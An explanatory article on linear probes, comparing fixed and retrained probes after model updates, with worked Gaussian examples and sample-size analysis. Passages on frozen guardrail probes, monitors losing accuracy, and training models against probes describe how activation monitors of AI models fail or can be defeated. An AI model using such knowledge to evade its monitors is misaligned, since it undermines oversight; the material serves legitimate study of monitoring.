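# Whether retrained linear probes reveal directions that fixed probes miss

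## What are fixed and retrained probes, and what is inferred from comparing them?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries at each stage of its computation, and developers have begun to use them to monitor deployed language models. Developers also fine-tune, compress and replace their networks. A probe trained on one version and kept fixed may do badly on the next version, while a probe retrained on that version does well. Many researchers infer from this pattern that the network now holds the information along a new direction, which the fixed probe does not measure. Whether the pattern supports that conclusion depends on what "a new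 direction" means, since the phrase covers at least four different claims.

### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. This list, for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word), is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is a vector of length one in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation lies along it, and adding a multiple of the direction moves the activation along it.

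To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier to them, usually by logistic regression. The network does not change. The fit produces a weight vector w, with one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and an offset b. For a new activation x, the probe's score is w·x + b, and the probe flags the input when the score reaches a threshold. The points where the score equals the threshold form a flat decision boundary perpendicular to w. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the score depends only on the component of x along w, so moving x perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged.

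A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the mean activation of one class from that of the other and rescale the result to length one. This is called the mean-difference direction. It may differ from w, because the best weights also depend on how the activations scatter around each mean.

Suppose a layer has two units. Two harmless prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two harmful prompts produce (4, 1) and (4, 3). The class means are (1, 2) and (4, 2), so the mean-difference direction lies along the first coordinate. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 returns that coordinate, and a threshold of 2.5 classifies all four prompts correctly.

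If an update to the network then adds 2 to the first coordinate of every activation, the harmless prompts score 3 and the harmful ones 6. The probe flags all four, so its accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and chance is 0.5. Here AUROC is still 1, because every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one.

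The same thing happens in real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmful-request probes so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated one. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. A researcher who looked only at errors at the old threshold might have retrained the probe when adjusting the threshold would have been enough.

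### A short history

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block of layers.

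The thermometer comparison suits fixed probes better than it suits the probes Alain and Bengio had in mind. Theirs were meant to show the best a linear classifier could do with the network's current features, so they had to be retrained when the network changed. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) recounts that researchers later began adding probe directions to activations to change a model's behaviour, a technique called steering. Fixed probes are important for monitoring because retraining a probe for every release means collecting labelled prompts again, which auditors would rather avoid.

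### Fixed and retrained probes

A fixed probe is trained once and then applied, with the same w and b, to a later model or to other data. Papers also call it frozen, static or transferred. A retrained probe is trained from scratch on the later model's activations or on the other data. Papers often call it refit, fresh or new, and Tsatsos calls it the successor model's "own probe". The fixed-retrained gap is the retrained probe's score minus the fixed probe's score on the same held-out examples.

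Papers use somewhat different terms for these probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes frozen and retrained probes from continuously updated ones, which continue training from their previous weights after each step of the model's training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) use two kinds of fixed probe: "training probes", which supply a signal that the model learns from, and "held-out probes", which are fitted before the model's training but not used in it.

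Researchers compare fixed and retrained probes in three main situations. The most common is after further training, when a developer has fine-tuned a model or distilled a stronger model's outputs into it, and they apply the old probe to activations from the changed weights.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) kept the model the same and tested frozen linear probes on new text. In random networks, the probes reached 20.6–28.9% accuracy when the text had numbered sentences and 11.1–12.2% when the same text had no numbering. The paper rightly concludes that a probe's failure to transfer to new text does not show that the information is absent.

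Finally, researchers may compare fixed and retrained probes after removing a direction. For a unit direction u, they replace each activation x with x − (x·u)u, which erases its component along u. A fixed probe whose weight vector is parallel to u then gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. People apply this kind of ablation to a model's refusal direction to get a model that does not refuse requests; *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a Llama 3 8B Instruct altered in this way as one of its starting models. If a retrained probe still recovers the property after a removal, a researcher might conclude, perhaps too quickly, that the model had a second direction all along.

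### The inference, step by step

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives the argument in its usual form. Duan trained safety probes on two language models, froze them, and found that many lost AUROC once the models had gone through fine-tuning. In 42 such cases Duan also trained a new probe on the updated model's activations, and the median new probe recovered 98.1% of what the old one had lost. The conclusion was that the signal "usually survives but shifts away from the frozen base-probe direction". Duan stops there, and says among the limitations that the study does not explain which internal directions move. The full argument goes one step further:

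1. The fixed probe fails on the new activations, so its weight vector no longer separates the classes. This assumes that the ranking has failed as well as the threshold, and that the test examples are of the kind the probe learned from.
2. The retrained probe succeeds, so the information is present in a form a linear classifier can read. This assumes that the success holds on examples outside the training set (a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by accident), and that the probe responds to the property itself and not to some cue, such as an alarming word, that tends to accompany it.
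3. The information is present and the fixed probe does not recover it, so it lies along a direction the fixed probe does not read. This assumes that the two weight vectors differ because the classes now differ along another direction, and not because the scatter within each class has changed or the fit has come out differently.
4. The old probe did not read this direction, so the model has learned it. This assumes that the classes did not already differ along it beforehand, and that training caused the change.

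Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model from Google, on toxic comments, with a penalty whenever a toxicity probe fired. Afterwards the penalised probe had an AUROC of 0.942, the held-out fixed probes 0.947 and the retrained probes 0.973. They write that toxicity remains separable "just along slightly different directions". They also suggest that fine-tuning lowers the scores but keeps toxic and non-toxic examples in the same order, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. These could both be true, but lowering the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot explain the gap of 0.026 between the held-out and retrained probes. A change of direction could explain the gap, but so could noise, since the experiment used a single random seed.

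### Four meanings of "a new direction exists"

After a different update, the two-unit layer might produce (1, 1) and (3, 1) for the harmless prompts and (1, 4) and (3, 4) for the harmful ones. The fixed probe still returns the first coordinate, which is 1 or 3 in both classes, so its AUROC is 0.5. A retrained probe with w = (0, 1) and a threshold of 2.5 classifies all four prompts correctly.

If a retrained probe scores higher than a fixed one on held-out data, then at the least a better classifier exists, which may be all that matters to someone who only needs a working monitor. The higher score reveals little about geometry, however, because quite different weight vectors can classify similarly well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted the failures of Llama-3.1-8B on medical material into three types. Probe weight vectors classified 51.2%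 correctly and "contrastive" vectors, which pointed in a different direction, classified 51.5% correctly, compared with 34.6% for a random control.

A stronger claim is that the class means now differ along another direction. One can check this without a probe by computing the mean-difference direction before and after the update and measuring the angle between the two. In the toy example the angle is 90°. Tsatsos measured angles of 17° to 35° between four base models and their successors, but the AUROC of the fixed probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. So a fixed probe can still work after the direction has turned by this much.

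A still stronger claim is that training created the difference. In the toy example, the update created it, because both class means had a second coordinate of 2 beforehand. For a real model, the retrained probe's success on the new activations cannot establish this, and someone has to measure the same direction in the old model too. This check matters because a probe can do well on structure that training did not create. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with a network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on features produced by random weights, before any training.

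Finally, one may mean that the model uses the direction. The toy example doesn't show whether it does, because that depends on the next layer. If that layer multiplies the second coordinate by zero, the difference between the classes has no effect on the output. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of probing in general. Because researchers train the probe separately from the model, a good probe score shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses the property to make predictions. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who gave every training example the same value of a property, making it useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

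### The four outcomes

If we label each probe's score as just good or bad, there are four possible results. The table shows what each result suggests at first sight.

| | Retrained probe good | Retrained probe bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probe good** | The old direction still works | Something went wrong in the retraining |
| **Fixed probe bad** | The information is present, along a direction the fixed probe does not read | The information is gone, or no linear probe can read it |

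Tsatsos's models belong in the top left cell and Duan's recovered probes in the bottom left, where the inference to a new direction begins. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) provides an example for the bottom right, a model trained to bring its activations closer to a probe's reconstruction of them. Retrained probes lost accuracy too, and the paper concludes that the information is "gone, not merely rotated". Elsewhere in the paper, old probes became outdated while the information survived, and a map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' performance in all nine cases.

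A fixed probe can outscore a retrained one, as in the top right cell, even though retraining could always recover the old weights. When Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer responses that a text classifier judged less toxic, the held-out fixed probes scored 0.866 and the retrained ones 0.770. Toxic responses had by then fallen from 23% to 11%, which may have left the retrained probes with few positive examples. Wehner and Fritz also describe their results as noisy.

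Real scores often fall between the cells. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) follows a language model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes to decode which task the prompt assigned to which entity. The fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Retraining therefore recovered about half of the loss, so the result could fit either cell of the bottom row. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that the fixed probe had become less compatible with the later checkpoints, and they decline to estimate how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from missing information.

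## Why can a fixed probe miss a difference that is there?

A linear probe turns an activation of several thousand numbers into one score, so most changes to an activation barely affect the score. A fixed probe can therefore miss a property that the network still represents. This geometry doesn't establish why a probe failed in a particular case, because several other changes to the activations can produce the same scores.

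### Which directions have no effect on the score?

People use the phrase "orthogonal to the decision boundary" loosely, both for the weight vector w and for directions that have no effect on the score. Only w, the direction to which the score responds most, is literally orthogonal to the boundary. The directions that have no effect on the score are perpendicular to w, so they run parallel to the boundary. In the two-unit layer of the previous section, w is (1, 0), so moving along the second coordinate doesn't change the score.

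In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the directions perpendicular to a probe's weight vector w fill a subspace of 4,095 dimensions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) defines the "probe-invisible subspace" of a set of probes as the directions to which none of them responds. Adding probes shrinks this subspace slowly, and ten probes with independent weight vectors still leave 4,086 dimensions. A randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, or an angle of about 89°. If an update created a difference between the classes along a direction unrelated to the old probe, the probe would therefore typically pick up less than 2% of it.

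If an update leaves the classes differing only along a direction perpendicular to the fixed probe's weight vector w, the fixed probe drops to chance, while a retrained one can do as well as before. To see how much of a real gap between the two probes this could explain, we need to know how they perform at angles below 90° and when the scatter within the classes also changes.

### How well can a probe separate two classes?

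Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix contains the variance of each coordinate within a class and describes how the coordinates vary together. Let Δ be the difference between the class means. Real activations fit this description only roughly, but it lets us work everything out exactly.

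The probe's scores are then Gaussian in each class too. Their means differ by w·Δ, and their variance is wᵀΣw. Dividing the distance between the means by the spread gives the separation:

d′(w) = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw)

To get AUROC, take one random example from each class and subtract the negative example's score from the positive one's. The result has mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so the chance that it is above zero is

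AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Separations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. Going from 3 to 4 adds only another 0.015, which is why Tsatsos converts AUROCs back into separations before comparing probes. The offset b and the threshold appear in neither formula.

Which weights give the largest separation? Define v = Σ^(1/2)w and m = Σ^(−1/2)Δ, which amounts to rescaling the space until the scatter is equally wide in every direction. The separation becomes v·m divided by the length of v, and this equals the length of m times cos φ, where φ is the angle between v and m. It is largest when φ is zero, so

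best w = Σ⁻¹Δ (or any positive multiple of it)

best d′ = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)

Any other probe achieves a fraction cos φ of the best separation. If the scatter was equally wide in every direction to begin with, φ is the angle between w and Δ, the special case that Tsatsos derives.

A retrained probe can always have the same weight vector as the fixed one. With unlimited data of the kind used for testing, the best retrained probe therefore separates the classes at least as well as the fixed one, however the activations are distributed. So when a retrained probe does worse, as in Wehner and Fritz's experiment with preference training, the cause must be how the researchers trained or tested it.

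There may have been too few examples to estimate good weights. The weights that minimise the training loss may also differ from those that maximise AUROC. Logistic regression penalises an example more the further it lies on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Given enough data, both give Σ⁻¹Δ for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, but they can give different probes if the activations have other distributions or there is a strong penalty on large weights. Finally, the training and test examples may differ in kind. Tsatsos trained probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another benchmark. In one of eight comparisons on that benchmark, using the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe scored about 0.763 and the model's own probe 0.735.

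### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations have mean (0, 0) on harmless prompts and (3, 0) on harmful ones. Within each class the variance is 1 in every direction, so the covariance Σ is the identity matrix I. The difference in means Δ is (3, 0). The fixed probe has w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the means. Its separation is 3 and its AUROC is 0.98. With equally many prompts in each class, its accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 0.93.

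Each row of the table shows the effect of one change to this starting point. Accuracy is for the fixed probe at its old threshold. The last two columns show how far the class-mean difference and the best weight vector have each turned.

| Update | Accuracy, old threshold | AUROC, fixed | AUROC, retrained | Turn of Δ | Turn of best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0° | 0° |
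| Translation by −3 along w | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0° | 0° |
| Information loss, Δ = (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0° | 0° |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 30° | 30° |
| Rotation by 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 90° | 90° |
| Correlated noise | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0° | 42° |
| Added difference, Δ = (3, 3) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 45° | 45° |

The **translation** update moves every activation by the same amount, as the first update in the previous section did. Only 7% of the harmful prompts now reach the threshold, but Δ and AUROC stay the same, and lowering the threshold to −1.5 brings accuracy back to 0.93.

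The frozen thresholds that Shire and Kim tested behaved much like this. When they reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-positive rate returned to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. The shift was not a pure translation, though, because they needed both the new mean and the new spread of the harmless prompts' scores to account for the change in the false-positive rate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a translation can also defeat a probe that a developer trains a model against.

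**Information loss.** If the class means move closer together, shrinking Δ to (1, 0), the best possible separation is 1. The fixed probe already achieves this, so retraining cannot improve the separation. A new threshold raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69, recovering less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Shire and Kim cite a similar result by Varshney on constructed scores, where a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a translation but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal.

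**Rotation.** Rotating Δ by 30° moves it to (2.6, 1.5). The fixed probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, and its AUROC drops by less than 0.02. Even at 35°, the largest angle that Tsatsos measured between a base model and its successor, AUROC would still be 0.96. The loss grows quickly at larger angles, with AUROC falling to 0.86 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°. Beyond 90° it is below 0.5, because the probe ranks harmful prompts below harmless ones. At 180° it is 0.02, which means that the old weight vector still measures the difference very well, but with the wrong sign.

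The direction that encodes a feature can rotate by 90° without any change in what the network computes. Suppose the update swaps the two units and also swaps the weights that the next layer applies to them. Every output of the network stays the same, but the fixed probe drops to 0.50, while a retrained probe scores 0.98. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then, under mild conditions, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer activations into the other's (plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases). So a difference along a direction that the old probe does not read may have existed before the update along another direction. The rotation alone is not enough to show that the model learned something.

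In real networks, different kinds of change occur together. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a pure rotation recovered only about half of the drift. Restoring the old probes also required stretching or shearing the space along about 16 to 64 dimensions, which changes the scatter within each class as well as the difference between classes.

**Correlated noise.** In the next case the class means do not move at all. Suppose the update makes the layer record something unrelated to harm, such as the length of the prompt, along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. This adds variance along u within both classes. With an added variance of 16, the covariance becomes

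Σ = I + 16uuᵀ = [[9, 8], [8, 9]]

The fixed probe still measures a difference of 3 between the class means, but the standard deviation of its scores has grown from 1 to √9 = 3. Its separation is therefore 3/3 = 1, and its AUROC falls to 0.76.

The retrained probe's weight vector, Σ⁻¹Δ, is (27, −24)/17, which points the same way as (9, −8) and is about 42° from the old one. Its separation is √(81/17), or 2.18, and its AUROC is 0.94. The second coordinate's weight is nearly as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the classes have the same mean on it and a probe that used it alone would have an AUROC of 0.50. It helps because it shares much of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it cancels most of that noise.

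The model still represented harm along the same direction. A researcher might well conclude from these results that the direction had changed, because the fixed probe failed and a retrained one recovered most of the loss.

Examining the two AUROCs more closely would not have prevented the mistake, because a different update can produce the same values. Suppose the noise is unit noise again, and the difference between the class means shrinks from 3 to 2.18 and turns by 63°, to about (1, 1.94). The separation is again 1 for the fixed probe and 2.18 for the retrained probe, so the AUROCs are 0.76 and 0.94, the same as with correlated noise. Telling the two updates apart requires measuring the class means and the scatter.

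### The best classifying direction and the concept's own direction

The correlated-noise case shows that the direction that best separates two classes can differ from the direction between their means. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) saves both the logistic-regression weight vector and the difference between the class means as versions of a behaviour's direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says the vector perpendicular to the boundary corresponds to the "truth direction", if such a direction exists.

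In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why a probe's weight vector can point away from the direction that represents truth. Suppose a language model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, and the unrelated feature varies among both true and false statements. Logistic regression then tilts its weights away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. The difference between the class means still points along the truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the mean difference as their probe's direction. When the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they multiply it by Σ⁻¹, which gives the best weight vector derived above. The resulting classifier is known as linear discriminant analysis.

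*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) uses n for the vector perpendicular to the boundary and t for the vector along which the feature changes. The two vectors coincide in the paper's ideal case, where the feature of interest is not correlated with any other.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two measurement channels, one that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and one that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, giving them weights of 1 and −1. Someone who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains some of it. In another example from the paper, two Gaussian classes differ only in the first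 channel, but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the other.

They also show how to recover the signal from the weights, by multiplying the weight vector by the data's covariance matrix. They call the result an activation pattern. In the worked example, Σ times (9, −8) is (17, 0), which lies along the first coordinate, as the class difference does.

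The angle can be larger in language models than the 42° of the worked example. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained probes to predict which activations would lead to the right answer. Across 150 probes on two models, the activation pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weight vectors and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 in Qwen-2.5-7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°.

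Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar weight vectors among the five had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, or angles of roughly 35° and 33°. The corresponding figure for the mean differences was 0.99. The network was the same each time, so an angle of this size between old and new weight vectors is weak evidence that an update has moved anything. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between the weights of old and new probes, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 for the mean-difference directions, but for this reason does not treat the weight cosines as measurements of rotation.

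In the Gaussian model, the directions Σ⁻¹Δ and Δ can never be exactly perpendicular, because their dot product is the square of the best separation, which is positive whenever the classes differ. They can come close, though. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) proves, in a more general setting, that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost orthogonal. It also shows that the two must line up closely if both have lengths near 1. For a probe whose score should rise by 1 when the feature is present, this is because w·Δ must equal 1. Two vectors of length 1 can satisfy this only if they are parallel, so if the vectors are nearly perpendicular, at least one must be long.

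*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the mean difference and a linear classifier's weight vector with the true direction of a concept. The researchers could determine that direction because they had put some of the concepts into the images themselves. In one dataset, they printed a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions and compared the network's activations for the same image with and without it. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, and on three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights separated the images better. The weights are therefore the better choice for a working monitor, but comparing mean differences on the same inputs before and after an update is a better way to test whether a representation has turned.

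The mean difference also has a weakness, since it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. If the harmful prompts in a dataset are also longer, the mean difference partly reflects length. Marks and Tegmark assume that the unrelated feature varies independently of the label, so a researcher has to choose data for which this is at least roughly true.

### When the old probe still works, and when no linear probe does

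If the new class difference is orthogonal to the fixed probe's direction, a retrained probe that finds the difference will outperform the fixed one, but a gap can also appear without full orthogonality. The 30° rotation produces a small gap, and correlated noise produces a large one with no rotation of the class difference. At least for Gaussian classes, an AUROC of exactly 0.50 for the fixed probe means that w·Δ is zero. This happens when the difference between the class means is orthogonal to w or when the means no longer differ, so the retrained probe is still needed to show that a difference exists.

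A fixed probe that still works also doesn't show that the representation is unchanged. In the last row of the table, the classes keep their difference of 3 along the first coordinate and gain another difference of 3 along the second. The second difference is perpendicular to w, so it doesn't affect the fixed probe's scores, and its accuracy and AUROC stay the same. The retrained probe's separation rises from 3 to 4.24, but its AUROC rises only from 0.98 to 0.999 because AUROC is so compressed near 1.

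That gap, about 0.015, is almost the same size as the gap after the 30° rotation, which left the classes no further apart than before. A researcher can't tell from the size of such a small gap between two good probes whether the model has added a difference or moved the one it had. Comparing the retrained probe's score with the old probe's score on the old model helps distinguish these cases. The retrained probe only matches that score after the rotation but exceeds it after the addition.

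Both fixed and retrained linear probes miss a property that no weighted sum of the network's activations can recover. Suppose every harmless prompt has the value 0 on some coordinate, while half of the harmful prompts have the value 3 and the other half −3. The mean is 0 in both classes. A linear probe that reads this coordinate ranks half of the harmful prompts above the harmless ones and half below, so its AUROC is 0.50, and changing the sign or size of its weight doesn't change that. But a probe that first squares the coordinate gets 9 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one, so it separates them perfectly.

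If an update changed a property from a linear encoding to one like this, both the fixed and the retrained linear probe would fall to chance, just as they would if the information were lost. Lee and Kondor treat linear probes as the simplest members of a family of polynomial probes. The next members, quadratic probes, can use squares and products of coordinates. In a test that required combining information from two tokens, a simple quadratic probe scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher in AUROC than a linear one on open Pythia models of several sizes. So when both linear probes fail, it is worth trying a quadratic one before concluding that the information is gone.

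## Could too few examples produce the gap?

The calculations so far used each class's exact mean and scatter. In practice, researchers estimate a probe's weights from labelled examples, often a few hundred, while an activation has thousands of coordinates. A probe trained this way can fit its training examples perfectly and still point far from the best direction. Two such probes can have different scores and very different weights even if they were trained on activations from the same unchanged model.

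### Why a perfect fit means little

In 1965 Thomas Cover, an information theorist, worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. There are eight ways to divide three points in a plane into two labelled classes, and a straight line can separate the classes in all eight, as long as the points don't lie on one line. With four points, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 labellings, and with six points for 32 of the 64. For N points in d dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear classifier with an offset can reproduce is

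share = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. The share is 1 for up to d + 1 points and exactly one half for 2(d + 1) points. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, and half of all labellings of 8,194 examples. The change is abrupt. At 7,800 examples almost every labelling still has a perfect split, and at 8,600 almost none does.

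A probe trained on 500 examples can reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random, so its training accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode the property.

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé et al., 2026) derives a similar result for linear regression. The training error falls to zero once the regression has as many dimensions as labelled examples. The paper also shows that, without a penalty on large weights, the variance in the fitted weights is highest near that point. A probe retrained on about 4,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions could therefore do worse on new data than one retrained on far fewer.

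### A gap on an unchanged model

It is easiest to calculate the effect of sample size for a mean-difference probe. Assume again that the activations in each class have variance 1 in every direction, and that the researcher has n examples per class. Averaging n examples leaves an error of variance 1/n in each coordinate of a class mean, so the difference between the two estimated means has an error of variance 2/n in each coordinate. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 2d/n. Almost all of it is perpendicular to the true difference Δ, which takes up only one of the d dimensions. By Pythagoras, the cosine between the probe and the true direction is about

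|Δ| / √(|Δ|² + 2d/n)

With |Δ| = 3, d = 4,096 and n = 250, the error has a length of 5.7, nearly twice that of the true difference. The cosine is 0.46, and the Gaussian formulas in the previous section give the probe an AUROC of 0.84 on new examples. With n = 5,000, the cosine rises to 0.92 and the AUROC to 0.97.

Suppose a researcher trained the fixed probe on 250 examples per class and the retrained probe on 5,000, and the model did not change in between. The fixed-retrained gap is 0.13, and it comes entirely from the difference in sample size. If the sample sizes were swapped, the gap would be −0.13, and the researcher might think the model had lost information.

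Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove a matching result in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A concept activation vector is the direction of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from randomly chosen inputs. If the concept examples stay fixed while the researcher draws N random inputs, the variance of a mean-difference direction is the trace of the inputs' covariance matrix divided by N. For unit noise this is d/N, the contribution of one class in the calculation above. They also trained 50 vectors at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 300, using image, text and other models. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for mean differences, logistic regression and support vector machines.

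Real activations vary more along some directions than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that activations with 8,192 coordinates had an effective dimensionality below 100, because most of the variance lay along a few directions. If the noise had variance 1 along 100 directions and almost none along the others, d in the formula would be 100. The table compares the two cases, again with |Δ| = 3. The "pair" columns give the cosine between two probes trained on separate samples of the same size.

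| Examples per class | AUROC, d = 4,096 | Pair cosine, d = 4,096 | AUROC, d = 100 | Pair cosine, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With 100 effective dimensions, going from 250 to 5,000 examples raises AUROC by less than 0.01. Results for real probes are probably closer to those in the right-hand columns, though this depends on the layer and the property. Cover's result can still apply when there are few effective dimensions, because a probe with large enough weights can use even tiny variations to fit its training labels. A penalty on large weights limits this.

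### What the angle between two probes shows

Two probes trained on separate samples have independent errors, so the cosine between them is about the product of their cosines with the true direction. At n = 250 in 4,096 dimensions, each probe's cosine with the true direction is about 0.46, so the cosine between the probes is about 0.21, an angle of 78°. Someone who measured this angle between an old probe and a new one might well conclude that the model now represents the property along a nearly perpendicular direction, even though the true direction had not changed.

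A small angle is better evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and two probes with a cosine of 0.9 are very unlikely to agree by chance. They may still agree because both respond to the same misleading cue, such as prompt length, or because the researcher trained both on the same inputs and they share the resulting errors. On an unchanged model, the same inputs give exactly the same mean-difference probe, however inaccurate it is.

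A researcher can estimate how much of an angle between probes is noise by training several probes for the same property on the same model and measuring the angles between them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) does this for concept activation vectors, averaging the cosine over pairs of vectors for the same concept with different random inputs. The five versions of each probe that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained offer a similar baseline. But any two of them shared three quarters of their training questions, so they probably have higher cosines, and understate the noise, compared with probes trained on entirely separate samples.

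The ordinary cosine has another weakness, which is that it counts every dimension equally. If the activations barely vary along some dimension, the probe's weight there has almost no effect on its scores, but it still affects the angle. Ying and colleagues therefore use a version that takes the covariance matrix Σ of the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data. One study trained probes on one kind of true and false statement, tested them on other kinds, and compared how well this measure and the ordinary cosine predicted the AUROC. The covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance and the ordinary cosine 56%. In one of the study's simulations, the ordinary cosine explained only 1%. If an old probe and a new one have a large angle between them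 but highly correlated scores, they are for most purposes the same probe.

Comparing scores also helps when two networks use different coordinates. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, and the probes differ by the same rotation, their scores are identical (apart from any difference in offsets), though their weight vectors may look unrelated. For this reason, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) compares probes from separately trained networks by their predictions.

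### How many examples do probes need?

Researchers often train probes successfully on quite small datasets. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used about 100 examples per class and cites other work in which a few hundred were enough. But the number needed depends heavily on the property being probed.

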